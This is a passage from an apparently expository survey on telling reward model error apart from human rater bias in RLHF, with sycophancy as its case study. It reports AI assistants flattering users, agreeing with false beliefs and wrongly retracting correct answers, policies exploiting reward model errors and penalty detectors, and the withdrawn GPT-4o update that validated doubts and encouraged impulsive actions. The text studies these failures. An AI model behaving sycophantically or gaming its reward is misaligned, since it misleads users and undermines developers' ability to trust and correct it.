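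With the β of 0.1 used in that experiment, the ideal formula predicts more than 99.9%. Training moved the policies in the predicted direction but by less than the formula predicts, so the formula is more reliable for the direction of the change than for its size.

Results with real raters were less regular. In the MultiPref labels, the log-odds of winning were 0.99 for markedly longer answers and 0.98 for answers with Markdown formatting. DPO made the smaller model's answers 96 tokens longer on average, but it raised the adjusted rate of Markdown by only 3.5 percentage points, which is less than the run-to-run uncertainty. Two features that win about equally often in the labels can therefore grow by very different amounts in training. One possible explanation is that formatted answers were also better in other ways, in which case Markdown itself added less to the reward than its log-odds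 suggest.

### A penalty that cancels the growth

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to training that would stop agreement from increasing. On prompts that contain a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer:

penalty = (1 / t) × ln(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers),

or nothing if this is negative. Where the penalty applies, agreement returns exactly to its starting share. Of all the policies that keep agreement at or below that share, the resulting policy is the closest, in KL divergence, to the one that ordinary training would have produced.

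For the steady 60% preference, the penalty is 0.405, the same as the bonus it removes. For the raters whose B was −0.09, the penalty is 0.38 at a tilt strength of 5, although a developer who looked only at average rewards would have seen no need for a penalty.

The penalty depends only on the finished reward, so a developer can apply it without knowing whether the raters or the reward model caused the tilt. But it preserves the starting policy's sycophancy, which is 20% in the example. It also needs a detector that can recognize both the false belief and the agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training. Because computing a penalty for every prompt takes a lot of computation, the team proposes a single value for all prompts, which would keep agreement steady only on average.

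Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with their penalty. They cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-N answers less sycophantic. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* mainly warns that penalizing one feature can shift optimization pressure to another. In one run reported in *BA-DPO*, a strong length penalty cut answers to 138 tokens, and the Markdown rate rose from 58% in the starting policy to 70%.

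### Tilt in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement. They took questions from factual benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggested an answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"), and in others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's position and 64 with an instruction to be accurate and correct mistakes.

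Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The team next tested whether this tilt predicts the effect of optimization. They divided the prompts by the direction of the tilt, sampled answers from a different language model and kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a tilt towards agreement and fell on prompts with a tilt towards correction, as predicted. The design partly guaranteed this result, since the team used the same reward model to sort the prompts and pick the answers. But the test does show that a tilt measured on answers written to a specification carries over to answers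 that another model writes without one.

The team also found more sycophancy in a public model trained with reinforcement learning than in the same model before that training. This fits the theory, but they had not trained the model on the rewards they measured, so the comparison is weak evidence about the mechanism.

None of these results shows that raters caused the tilt, because the measured reward gap combines B with reward model error, and no raters compared these answers.

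Lack of knowledge is one plausible source of error. A reward model with 0.4 billion parameters may not have learned that muscle cannot turn into fat, the subject of one of the test questions. If a reward model could not tell true answers from false ones and had no bias towards agreement, it would still favour agreement on about half of the prompts by chance. The observed rate of 30 to 40% is lower, so it need not reflect a general bias towards agreement.

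Style is another possible explanation. The two instructions may have produced answers that differed in warmth, confidence or length as well as in agreement, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or intensity of sentiment. Some prompts also lacked a clear mistake to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue.

The base model may also contribute to a reward model's leanings. Christian and colleagues found that it did when they trained reward models from different base models on identical labels. They studied words about values rather than agreement with users, but their result shows that we can't generally infer raters' leanings from those of the reward model.

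When Shapira and colleagues attribute such a tilt to the raters' feedback, they assume, among other things, unlimited labels, a reward model that can represent any scores and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. They acknowledge that real training meets none of these conditions, and that a poor fit or overoptimization of a faulty reward could change the outcome. They prove that biased raters are enough to produce growing sycophancy. Finding out whether raters caused it in a particular system would require their votes on the same agreeing and correcting answers that the reward model scored.

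## Tests that separate reward model error from rater bias

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers and consistently choose the worse answer on 10 of them. A reward model that copies the raters will predict all 100 labels correctly, while one that always scores the better answer higher will predict only 90 correctly. A developer who compares the two models by their accuracy on held-out labels will keep the one that reproduces the raters' mistakes.

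Something similar happens with real labels. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) searched HH-RLHF's test set for reversed labels, which record the worse answer as the winner. They flagged labels that clashed with those on similar conversations, then had language models judge whether the flagged labels were reversed. Aligned models disagreed with the label 73 to 83% of the time when the judges confirmed a reversal, and 87 to 95% of the time when judges from three model families all confirmed it. Each disagreement lowers a model's measured accuracy, even though the model was probably right. This is uncertain because the judges were also language models and may share preferences with the models they agreed with.

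### What behavior alone cannot reveal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that behavior alone cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it, so a better analysis of the same labels would not solve the problem.

They describe a person by a reward function R, which records what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behavior and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, p(R). For any behavior and any R, some planner produces that behavior from that R, such as one that ignores R and always produces the observed behavior. Watching the person therefore cannot rule out any reward function, even if the observer can predict every action.

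The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. Since p and R together generate the behavior in one short step, no explanation can be much simpler than the behavior itself. Three absurd explanations come close to that limit:

- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
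- The person wants to do exactly what they do, so they never make a mistake.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do and always fails.

We also cannot use simplicity to tell a sensible explanation from one that reverses the reward. If a planner p and a reward R explain the behavior, so do a planner that minimizes where p maximizes and a reward of −R, and the program for the second explanation is only slightly longer.

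The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the right explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a formal proof, that the right explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

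Suppose a rater picks a flattering answer over a plain one 80% of the time, which is 1.39 in log-odds. The rater may value the flattering answer 1.39 points more and have no bias, value the two equally and have a bias of 1.39 toward flattery, or value the plain answer 1.39 points more and have a bias of 2.77 toward flattery. The preference labels fit all three explanations equally well.

People nevertheless judge one another's mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as reasonable behavior, which they call normative assumptions because observation alone cannot supply them. An outside standard plays the same role for preference labels. For example, if a developer assumes that someone who asks a factual question wants a true answer, a fact check can show when raters choose badly.

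Labels from several raters narrow the possibilities a little. *BA-DPO* proves that votes can show how much more one rater favors a feature than another does, if shared comparisons link the raters and only one answer in each has the feature. But votes cannot show a bias that every rater shares, so the paper treats the choice of a baseline as a normative decision.

These proofs limit only what developers can learn about rater bias. They can still measure reward model error directly by comparing the model's scores with its raters' choices on the same pairs of answers.

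### Giving the same pairs to fresh raters

The most direct test compares how the reward model and people rate the same answers. It needs controlled pairs, which are two versions of an answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. Ordinary answers can differ in several features at once. Flattering answers may also be longer, for example, so a reward model that gives longer answers higher scores will appear to reward flattery.

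Language models can write such pairs, but they tend to make other changes too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever feature it was asked to change. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for a cheerful tone and subtracts 0.5 for typos. A gloomy answer with typos scores −0.5 and its cheerful rewrite, without typos, scores 1, so the tone seems to be worth 1.5 points instead of 1.

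Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite. When GPT-4o makes the cheerful version gloomy again, the typos stay corrected and the answer scores 0. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives the right effect, 1 point. In general,

effect of a feature = average of r(rewritten version with the feature) − r(rewritten version without it).

Reber and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average if the side changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and affect the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. The side changes are large enough to matter. When the team changed the sentiment of HH-RLHF answers and then changed it back, the reward scores did not return to their original distribution.

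*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used double rewriting to study five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions and turned each answer into a controlled pair. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from users of Chatbot Arena. Those for sycophancy contained an opinion, and those for vagueness were mostly research questions about language technology, which need specific answers. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. Four public reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored the same pairs.

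The researchers measured skew, the share of pairs on which a judge picks the version with the exaggerated feature. They also counted conflicts, in which a reward model and the human majority picked different versions. Conflicts occurred in 39.4% of cases on average, but the rate varied greatly between features.

Reward models picked the more structured version 89.5% of the time. People picked it about as often, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. If an outside standard showed that these answers would be better as prose, people would be wrong as well as the reward models.

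On jargon, by contrast, people picked the version with more of it only 20.9% of the time, while the reward models picked it 47.5% of the time. A developer who saw only the 47.5% might conclude that the reward models had no problem with jargon. The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, although two judges choosing independently at those rates would disagree on 49%. On vagueness, the reward models picked the vaguer version about 61% of the time and again disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs.

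Comparing skew alone can also hide disagreement on individual pairs. People picked the more sycophantic version about half the time and the reward models did so slightly less often, but the reward models disagreed with people's choices on 40.6% of pairs.

The correlations of +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people come from the same experiment. For each pair, the team calculated the difference between the two versions on a measurable quantity, such as token count, and correlated it with the choice. Both correlations are averages over all five features, so they combine the near agreement on structure with the wide gaps on jargon and vagueness.

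### How far to trust the comparison

With 100 pairs, the margin of error on a rate near 50% is about 10 percentage points. That is small enough to show that the reward models' skew on length (60.1%) was larger than people's (33.7%), but too large to measure the gap precisely.

The raters also disagreed with one another. The paper scores a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so three people choosing at random would average 75% agreement. Actual agreement was 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy. The majority's choice on a single pair therefore depended heavily on chance, and even a perfect reward model would often have disagreed with it. Agreement was higher on jargon (77.3%), structure (80.7%) and vagueness (85.7%), but the raters for vagueness were three of the paper's authors, who knew what they were testing.

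Some pairs may have differed in more than the intended feature. To produce the less vague version, the researchers told GPT-4o to explain one aspect in greater depth, which probably added information. For structure, the appendix gives the wrong instruction for the second rewrite, which is to remove agreeable language instead of lists. This may be a copying error, but if they used that instruction, the structure pairs did not isolate structure.

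A more basic problem is that the fresh raters were unlike the original ones. All four reward models learned from the second version of a public preference dataset described in *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). In the first version, people supplied only about 17% of the labels, GPT-4 supplied 10%, and another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied 73%. The second version omits about 5,000 of the pairs that ArmoRM labeled, which barely changes these proportions.

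The comparison therefore shows that the reward models depart from people like the fresh raters, but they may have learned faithfully from the raters they had. For example, in a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. The reward models' skew of 47.5% is much closer to this than to the fresh raters' 20.9%. These figures are not strictly comparable, because training pairs differ in many ways at once. But ArmoRM is public, so researchers could easily check whether the reward models had copied its preferences by scoring the controlled pairs with it.

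The fresh raters also worked under unusual conditions. Each judged at most three pairs per feature and had to write a detailed justification. If these conditions made them more careful than ordinary raters, part of the conflict reflects ordinary raters' bias.

The team repeated the test with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The models picked the more sycophantic version roughly 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, and differed most from people on length and vagueness. These models have their own training histories, so the Skywork labels are unlikely to be the only source of such preferences. A developer who used language models as the fresh raters could therefore miss a fault that they shared with the reward model.

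Finally, the team retrained the reward models on new pairs. To make them, they took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the losing answer and kept the original winner. With 500 to 1,000 examples per feature, the average conflict with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 17 percentage points on jargon and 23 on vagueness, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% on sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% on structure. The reward models had not been more sycophantic than people to begin with, so teaching them to penalize sycophancy moved them further from people's judgments. The 95% intervals for the changes on length, structure and sycophancy all include zero.

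Retraining a reward model does not show whether a preference came from its raters or from model error. If the model favors jargon, for example, new labels that penalize jargon should reduce that preference in either case.

All these tests cover only features that somebody thought to examine. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to propose, in its own words, which feature made one answer score higher than another. They added the proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal passed if the first score rose and the second fell. Across three reward models, between 38% and 48% of proposals from the trained explainers passed. The method can reveal preferences nobody suspected, but it involves no new human raters, so it cannot show whether people share those preferences. It also rewrites each answer only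 once, so side changes such as corrected typos could affect the scores.

### Comparing the weights behind labels and scores

A second test uses ordinary answers and separates their features statistically. A developer records which features each answer has, then fits two regressions on the same pairs:

log-odds that raters prefer A = sum of a × (feature in A − feature in B)

r(A) − r(B) = sum of b × (feature in A − feature in B)

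Raters give each feature a weight a, and the reward model gives it a weight b. The difference b − a estimates the reward model error on that feature. In the earlier example of two equally good answers, the weights for length are a = 0.20 and b = 1.39, so the estimated error is 1.19. Deciding how much of a is bias still requires an outside standard.

Omitted features can distort both regressions. If longer answers tend to be more accurate and the regressions leave out accuracy, the coefficients on length will include some of accuracy's effect. This alone doesn't necessarily create a gap between a and b. But if accuracy affects the raters' judgments and not the reward model's scores, the gap on length will be wrong too.

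In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) ran the regression on reward scores. They used GPT-4 Turbo to tag answers from all 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and eloquence. They then compared two public reward models with 435 million parameters each, one trained on three other datasets and the other on those three plus HH-RLHF.

Comparing a reward model trained with and without a set of labels can help rule out those raters as the source of a preference. The weight on harmlessness was −0.85 without HH-RLHF and +2.09 with it, so the reward model had evidently learned harmlessness from those labels. The weight on eloquence was 1.40 without HH-RLHF and 0.81 with it, so HH-RLHF's raters cannot be the original source of the bonus for eloquence, although raters for the other datasets might be.

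The team also found that the reward model trained on HH-RLHF scored the losing answer higher on 26% of pairs. They call this "alignment resistance". The table divides the pairs by whether each reward model's scores matched the label. The last column leaves out the 73% of pairs on which GPT-4 Turbo's tags favored neither answer.

| Matched the label without HH-RLHF training? | Matched it with that training? | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label |
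|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 48% | 86% |
| No | Yes | 26% | 74% |
| No | No | 18% | 34% |
| Yes | No | 8% | 47% |

When neither reward model matched the label, GPT-4 Turbo also disagreed with it about two thirds of the time. Revel and colleagues suggest that the models share a concept of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the raters' choices.

This does not prove that the raters were wrong. GPT-4 Turbo only tagged the answers, and the team turned its tags into preferences by putting helpfulness ahead of harmlessness. If a rater correctly chose a refusal over helpful instructions for something dangerous, that rule counted GPT-4 Turbo as disagreeing with the rater's label. The tags also depended on the model, since smaller language models often gave different ones, especially for eloquence and sentiment.

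Other studies of HH-RLHF give some support to the reward model. In *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), people checked 50 sampled questions and found that more than 40% of the preferred answers were incorrect. This shows that the labels are a poor guide to truth, but not that raters picked the worse answer, since the rejected answers may have been no better. *RLTHF* (2025) is more directly relevant. It trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, reversed the 25% of labels that conflicted with the reward model's scores, and trained one policy on the new labels and another on the originals. The policy trained on the new labels improved more. One reason could be that they were more consistent and therefore easier to learn.

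Song and colleagues tracked individual labels during training and found that the policy came to agree with 71% of ordinary labels but only 41% of those the language model judge had confirmed as mistakes. When they corrected or removed flagged labels and retrained from scratch, overall accuracy rose by 0.5 to 0.6%.

Together, these results suggest that the reward model in *SEAL* was right on many of the pairs where it disagreed with the label. Each pair has only one label, and given the noise ceiling for HH-RLHF, we would expect about this much disagreement even if the reward model made no errors.

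These disagreements also don't include cases of faithfully learned bias, because a pair counts as a match when the reward model copies its raters' mistake.

### Collecting more labels from the same raters

More labels from the same raters can reduce reward model error but leave rater bias in place. A developer can use this difference to test where a reward model's lean towards a feature comes from.

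The test requires several training runs, each with more labels than the last. The figures below are invented and continue the example in which raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time.

| Number of labels | 10,000 | 40,000 | 160,000 | 640,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's bonus for length | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Each fourfold increase halves the bonus's distance from 0.20, the raters' own log-odds, so the bonus is approaching 0.20 rather than zero. Because real results will be less regular, a developer would need several sizes and several random seeds to estimate the limit.

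A lean that stops shrinking as labels are added may come from the reward model rather than the raters. In the experiments by Christian and colleagues, reward models built on different language models still differed after training on the same set of about 100,000 labels. The developer should therefore collect many votes on a small set of controlled pairs and compare the log-odds of those votes with the log-odds the reward model finally predicts. If the reward model's lean levels off at 0.60 and the raters' lean is 0.20, the remaining 0.40 is reward model error that more labels of the same kind are not removing.

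The raters and their working conditions must stay the same. If a developer collects the first labels during a stressful month and the rest during a calm one, a fall in rater bias could look like a better fit by the reward model. This is difficult to check with public datasets. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that these often include timestamps but usually lack records of workload or breaks.

Comparing datasets of different sizes cannot replace this test. Liu and colleagues trained the same 27-billion-parameter model separately on two collections. It scored 93.8 on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, after training on their 80,000 selected pairs, and 88.1 after training on about 700,000 pairs from another mixture. The collections also differed in their raters, prompts and answers, so the scores are weak evidence about the effect of quantity.

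Developers can avoid the problem of changing raters by using feedback from a known rule. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, trained small language models on a reward that added up the sentiment scores of words, divided the total by five and limited it to between −10 and 10. Because the formula gives the correct feedback for any text, any real departure from it is a learning error. The team used the models' internal activity to estimate what they had learned, so mistakes in the estimates could look like mistakes in the models. Such experiments can test methods for finding errors, but a formula has none of the biases people have.

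### Giving raters more time, knowledge or help

A developer can also test the raters themselves by improving the conditions that the previous test keeps fixed. The raters judge the same pairs again with more time, a source to consult or an expert's explanation. If their choices move towards the outside standard, the original labels contained a bias that better conditions can reduce.

Some raters would change their answers on a second attempt even without extra help, so the developer needs a control group that judges the pairs again without it. Suppose 55% of raters first choose the longer of two equally good answers. On the second attempt, 54% of the control group choose it, compared with 48% of the group with help. The help lowered the share by 6 percentage points, or 0.24 in log-odds, and the remaining point of the drop from 55% may be chance.

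Showing raters a contrasting example is one inexpensive way to help them. Song and colleagues tested contrasting examples on HelpSteer2, where raters had scored answers separately. Their method flagged suspicious answers with the top score and paired them with similar answers that had low scores. A language model then checked whether both answers had the same flaw. It found a contradiction in 18 of 70 pairs, compared with 4 of 70 in a control sample. The flaws included invented citations and wrong dates, which are easy to miss when reading one answer alone. The team did not show the pairs to the original raters, so we don't know whether people would correct their own scores in the same way.

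Helping raters can introduce a new bias. Raters who receive a list of factual errors may give too much weight to trivial ones, and an AI assistant may persuade raters of something false. The developer has to check the new labels against the outside standard instead of assuming that slower judgments are better.

Unchanged labels don't prove that the raters were right, either, because extra time won't correct a misconception that also appears in the source they consult. This test also doesn't measure reward model error by itself. To measure that, the developer must compare the reward model with the original raters' votes, collected under the original conditions.

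### Following three measures through training

The tests so far use answers that people chose or wrote for testing, but a policy in training may produce quite different ones. Developers can save copies of the policy at several points, compare each copy's answers with the starting policy's, and record separately how often the copy's answers win according to the reward model, the raters, and the outside standard.

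In the invented example below, a panel of experts with plenty of time provides the outside standard. The last two rows convert the percentages to log-odds and apply the same subtraction as before.

| | Midway through training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Wins predicted by the reward model | 80% | 95% |
| Wins among raters | 70% | 60% |
| Wins by the outside standard | 60% | 45% |
| Reward model error | +0.54 | +2.54 |
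| Rater bias | +0.44 | +0.61 |

Midway through, the policy has improved, and the two faults are about equally large. By the end, it is slightly worse than at the start, and most of the gap is reward model error. The raters still prefer the new answers, so a developer who relied on their approval alone would miss the decline. The conversion is approximate because it averages over many different pairs.

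If reward rises while the raters' approval falls, the policy is exploiting reward model error, as in the overoptimization experiments. If approval rises while correctness stays level or falls, raters are accepting answers they should reject. But the reward model did not necessarily learn this weakness from its raters, as the dispute over the question-answering experiments by Wen, Zhong and colleagues illustrates.

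The table lists the main results that each test can produce.

| Test | Result | What it implies | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same controlled pairs for the reward model and fresh raters | Reward model favors the feature more than raters do | Reward model error | Fresh raters differ from the original ones, or the rewriting changed something else |
| Same controlled pairs for the reward model and fresh raters | Both favor the feature equally | Faithful learning, and rater bias if the outside standard disagrees | Equal skews can hide different choices on individual pairs |
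| Same regression on labels and reward scores | Feature has more weight in the scores | Reward model error | Missing features or unreliable tags |
| More labels from the same raters | Lean shrinks | Too few labels caused part of it | Raters' working conditions improved in the meantime |
| More labels from the same raters | Lean levels off at the raters' own preference | Faithful learning | Too few votes to measure the raters' preference |
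| More labels from the same raters | Lean levels off elsewhere | Reward model error that more labels of this kind do not remove | New labels may not cover the relevant answers |
| More time, knowledge or help for raters | Labels move towards the outside standard | Rater bias | Raters may change their answers without help |
| Three measures during training | Reward rises and raters' approval falls | Reward model error | Raters or their instructions changed during training |
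| Three measures during training | Approval rises and the outside standard does not | Rater bias on the new answers | The reward model may not have learned it from the raters |

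## Tracing sycophancy to its source

Sycophancy is a useful fault for trying these tests because researchers have looked for its cause in the labels, in reward models and in the rest of training, and they disagree about the answer. People may like to hear that they are right, in which case a reward model that learns faithfully from them will reward agreement. Raters may instead mostly reward agreement with users who are right, and the reward model may extend that reward to users who are wrong. Much of the behavior may also come from parts of training that don't use preference labels.

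### What the labels reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. All five assistants had learned partly from human feedback, so the team then examined human preference labels.

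"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" sampled 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. It then fitted the same kind of regression as before to predict the raters' choices from these features, which gave each feature a weight.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. A shift from 50% to 56% is a change of 0.24 in log-odds, about the size of the raters' length bias in the running example.

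Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances of being preferred. The regression includes truthfulness, so if GPT-4 judged it well, the weight on agreement reflects more than credit for being correct. But the regression gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong, so that weight would be positive even if raters gave extra credit for agreement only when the user was right.

The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Both figures are close to the noise ceiling for HH-RLHF, so the 23 features account for most of what anyone could predict about these raters' choices. The large reward model may still have relied on different features.

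### People and a reward model on the same mistakes

To see what happens when the user is wrong, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They prepared three answers to each prompt. A person wrote a bare correction, and a language model wrote a correction with an explanation. The same model also wrote 4,096 answers agreeing with the user, and the team kept the one that an earlier reward model scored highest.

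The reward model behind Claude 2, which had learned helpfulness from people and harmlessness from AI raters, then scored the answers. It scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions, but much of this may have little to do with agreement. The bare corrections contained no detail, while the sycophantic answers had been selected for qualities that such reward models score highly. The explained corrections are a fairer comparison, and the reward model usually scored them above the sycophantic answers. On the hardest misconceptions, however, it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

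Whether that is reward model error depends on what people would choose. Sharma and colleagues reasoned that if people reliably preferred the truth, developers could improve the reward model by collecting more human feedback, because the new labels would favor the correction. If people also fell for the sycophantic answers, more labels would reinforce the mistake. For each misconception, the team showed the sycophantic answer and the explained correction to five crowdworkers without internet access. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The team concluded that feedback from unaided non-experts may not be enough to eliminate sycophancy.

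The conclusion is rightly cautious, because raters whose preference for the truth is less reliable still prefer it overall. They mislead the reward model only on misconceptions where most of them choose wrongly. More feedback might also fail because some of a reward model's leanings persist even after 100,000 labels, a reason the argument leaves out.

The hardest misconceptions are also the least certain to be false. The team ranked difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true, and they warn that a few may be true. Those would probably be among the ones ranked hardest, and agreeing with the user about them would be correct.

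### When the user is right

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) count only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, meaning agreement with a claim that calls for correction or qualification. They object to counting all agreement because a user who says that the Earth orbits the Sun should be told that this is correct.

The paper's grader is a language model that first labels each of the user's claims as valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then places the answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 test items, its verdicts on whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority judgment of three of the paper's authors 92% of the time.

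The team applied the grader to labels from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Community Alignment, raters from five countries choose among four answers. Each gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer had more of a given trait minus the share in which it had less.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
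| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap in agreeableness, all claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Gap in agreeableness, valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Gap in agreeableness, invalid moral claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
| Gap in inappropriate agreement | +2.3% | +2.0% | +0.1% |
| Gap in inappropriate challenges | −2.5% | −4.1% | −0.7% |

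Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Some of that preference is sound, since in all three datasets the preferred answers were less likely than the rejected ones to challenge the user without good reason. In Chatbot Arena, the gap between preferred and rejected answers was twice as large for unwarranted challenges as for inappropriate agreement.

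On invalid moral claims, however, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favored the answer that sided with the user, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favored the one that didn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspect that the rater's role matters, because a voter on Chatbot Arena picks whatever they personally like. But the two datasets also differ in their users and answers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the role. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people are most biased when they rate replies to their own prompts. This fits Chatbot Arena, but HH-RLHF's crowdworkers also wrote their own prompts and had a gap of only +3.4%.

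The preference varied even within Chatbot Arena. When a user made an invalid claim but seemed open to correction, the less agreeable answer won slightly more often (a gap of −3.5%).

These effects are modest, and the measurement is rough. Grading with two other language models also gave positive overall gaps in all three collections, but any two graders matched only 54 to 61% of the time on which answer was more agreeable or whether the two tied. The answers were also ordinary ones, so some may have won because they were clearer or longer.

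### How good labels can teach a bad rule

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general, even when raters rewarded it for the right reason. They did not train a reward model to test this, but the arithmetic behind it is simple.

Suppose, as an invented example, that users are right in 80% of the labeled conversations. Raters choose the answer that agrees with the user 70% of the time when the user is right and 40% of the time when the user is wrong. A reward model that detects agreement but not whether the claim is true has to give agreement the same bonus in both cases. Its best fit is the overall rate at which raters choose the agreeing answer, 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 64%. The table gives log-odds in brackets.

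| | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raters choose the agreeing answer | 70% (+0.85) | 40% (−0.41) |
| Reward model's prediction | 64% (+0.58) | 64% (+0.58) |
| Reward model error | −0.27 | +0.98 |

Most raters were right in both columns, yet the policy receives 0.58 points for endorsing a falsehood. More labels in the same proportions would not change this bonus, because the reward model lacks subject knowledge, not examples. Held-out accuracy would barely reveal the problem either, since a reward model that always predicts agreement is right 64% of the time and one that identified which users were wrong could reach only 68%.

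Real reward models encode many facts, so they should make this mistake mainly on claims they can't classify as true or false. The 45% figure for the hardest misconceptions fits that prediction. It fits faithful learning about as well, because people also became less reliable on them.

Another result from Sharma and colleagues suggests that failure to detect sycophancy is only part of the explanation. They began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees to give them. The same Claude 2 reward model then picked less sycophantic answers, so it evidently could detect some of the sycophancy it otherwise rewarded. It is not known whether raters given the same reminder would also have chosen differently.

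The controlled pairs described earlier do not show whether sycophancy comes from reward model error or rater bias. Overall, reward models favored sycophancy no more than people did, but their choices often differed from people's on individual pairs. A reward model that over-generalized could produce this result by scoring agreement with mistaken users too high and agreement with correct users too low. A more direct test would be to train a reward model only on labels about valid claims and then measure how it scores agreement with false ones.

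### People rating advice about themselves

Crowdworkers judging a stranger's misconception have little at stake. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied people with more reason to want agreement. In two of its experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a personal dispute, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or condemned what they had done.

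Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the source more and were more willing to use it again (by 13% in the live chats). The sycophantic chatbot left people 25% more convinced they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship than the condemning one did.

These experiments used no reward model, so reward model error cannot explain the ratings. If Reddit's verdict is used as the standard for correctness, the imagined disputes show rater bias directly, since people rated the wrong reply higher.

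The live chats are harder to interpret. According to the study's preprint, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so a chatbot that condemned every user may have deserved its lower ratings. The study did not test a balanced reply, which people might have liked better than either extreme. Each participant also rated only one kind of reply, so the ratings do not measure the share of people who would choose flattery when shown both.

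*ELEPHANT* (2025), an earlier study by the same group, looked for this preference in existing labels by comparing preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three datasets. The answers raters preferred offered more emotional validation, which is not always a fault, and used more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

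### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

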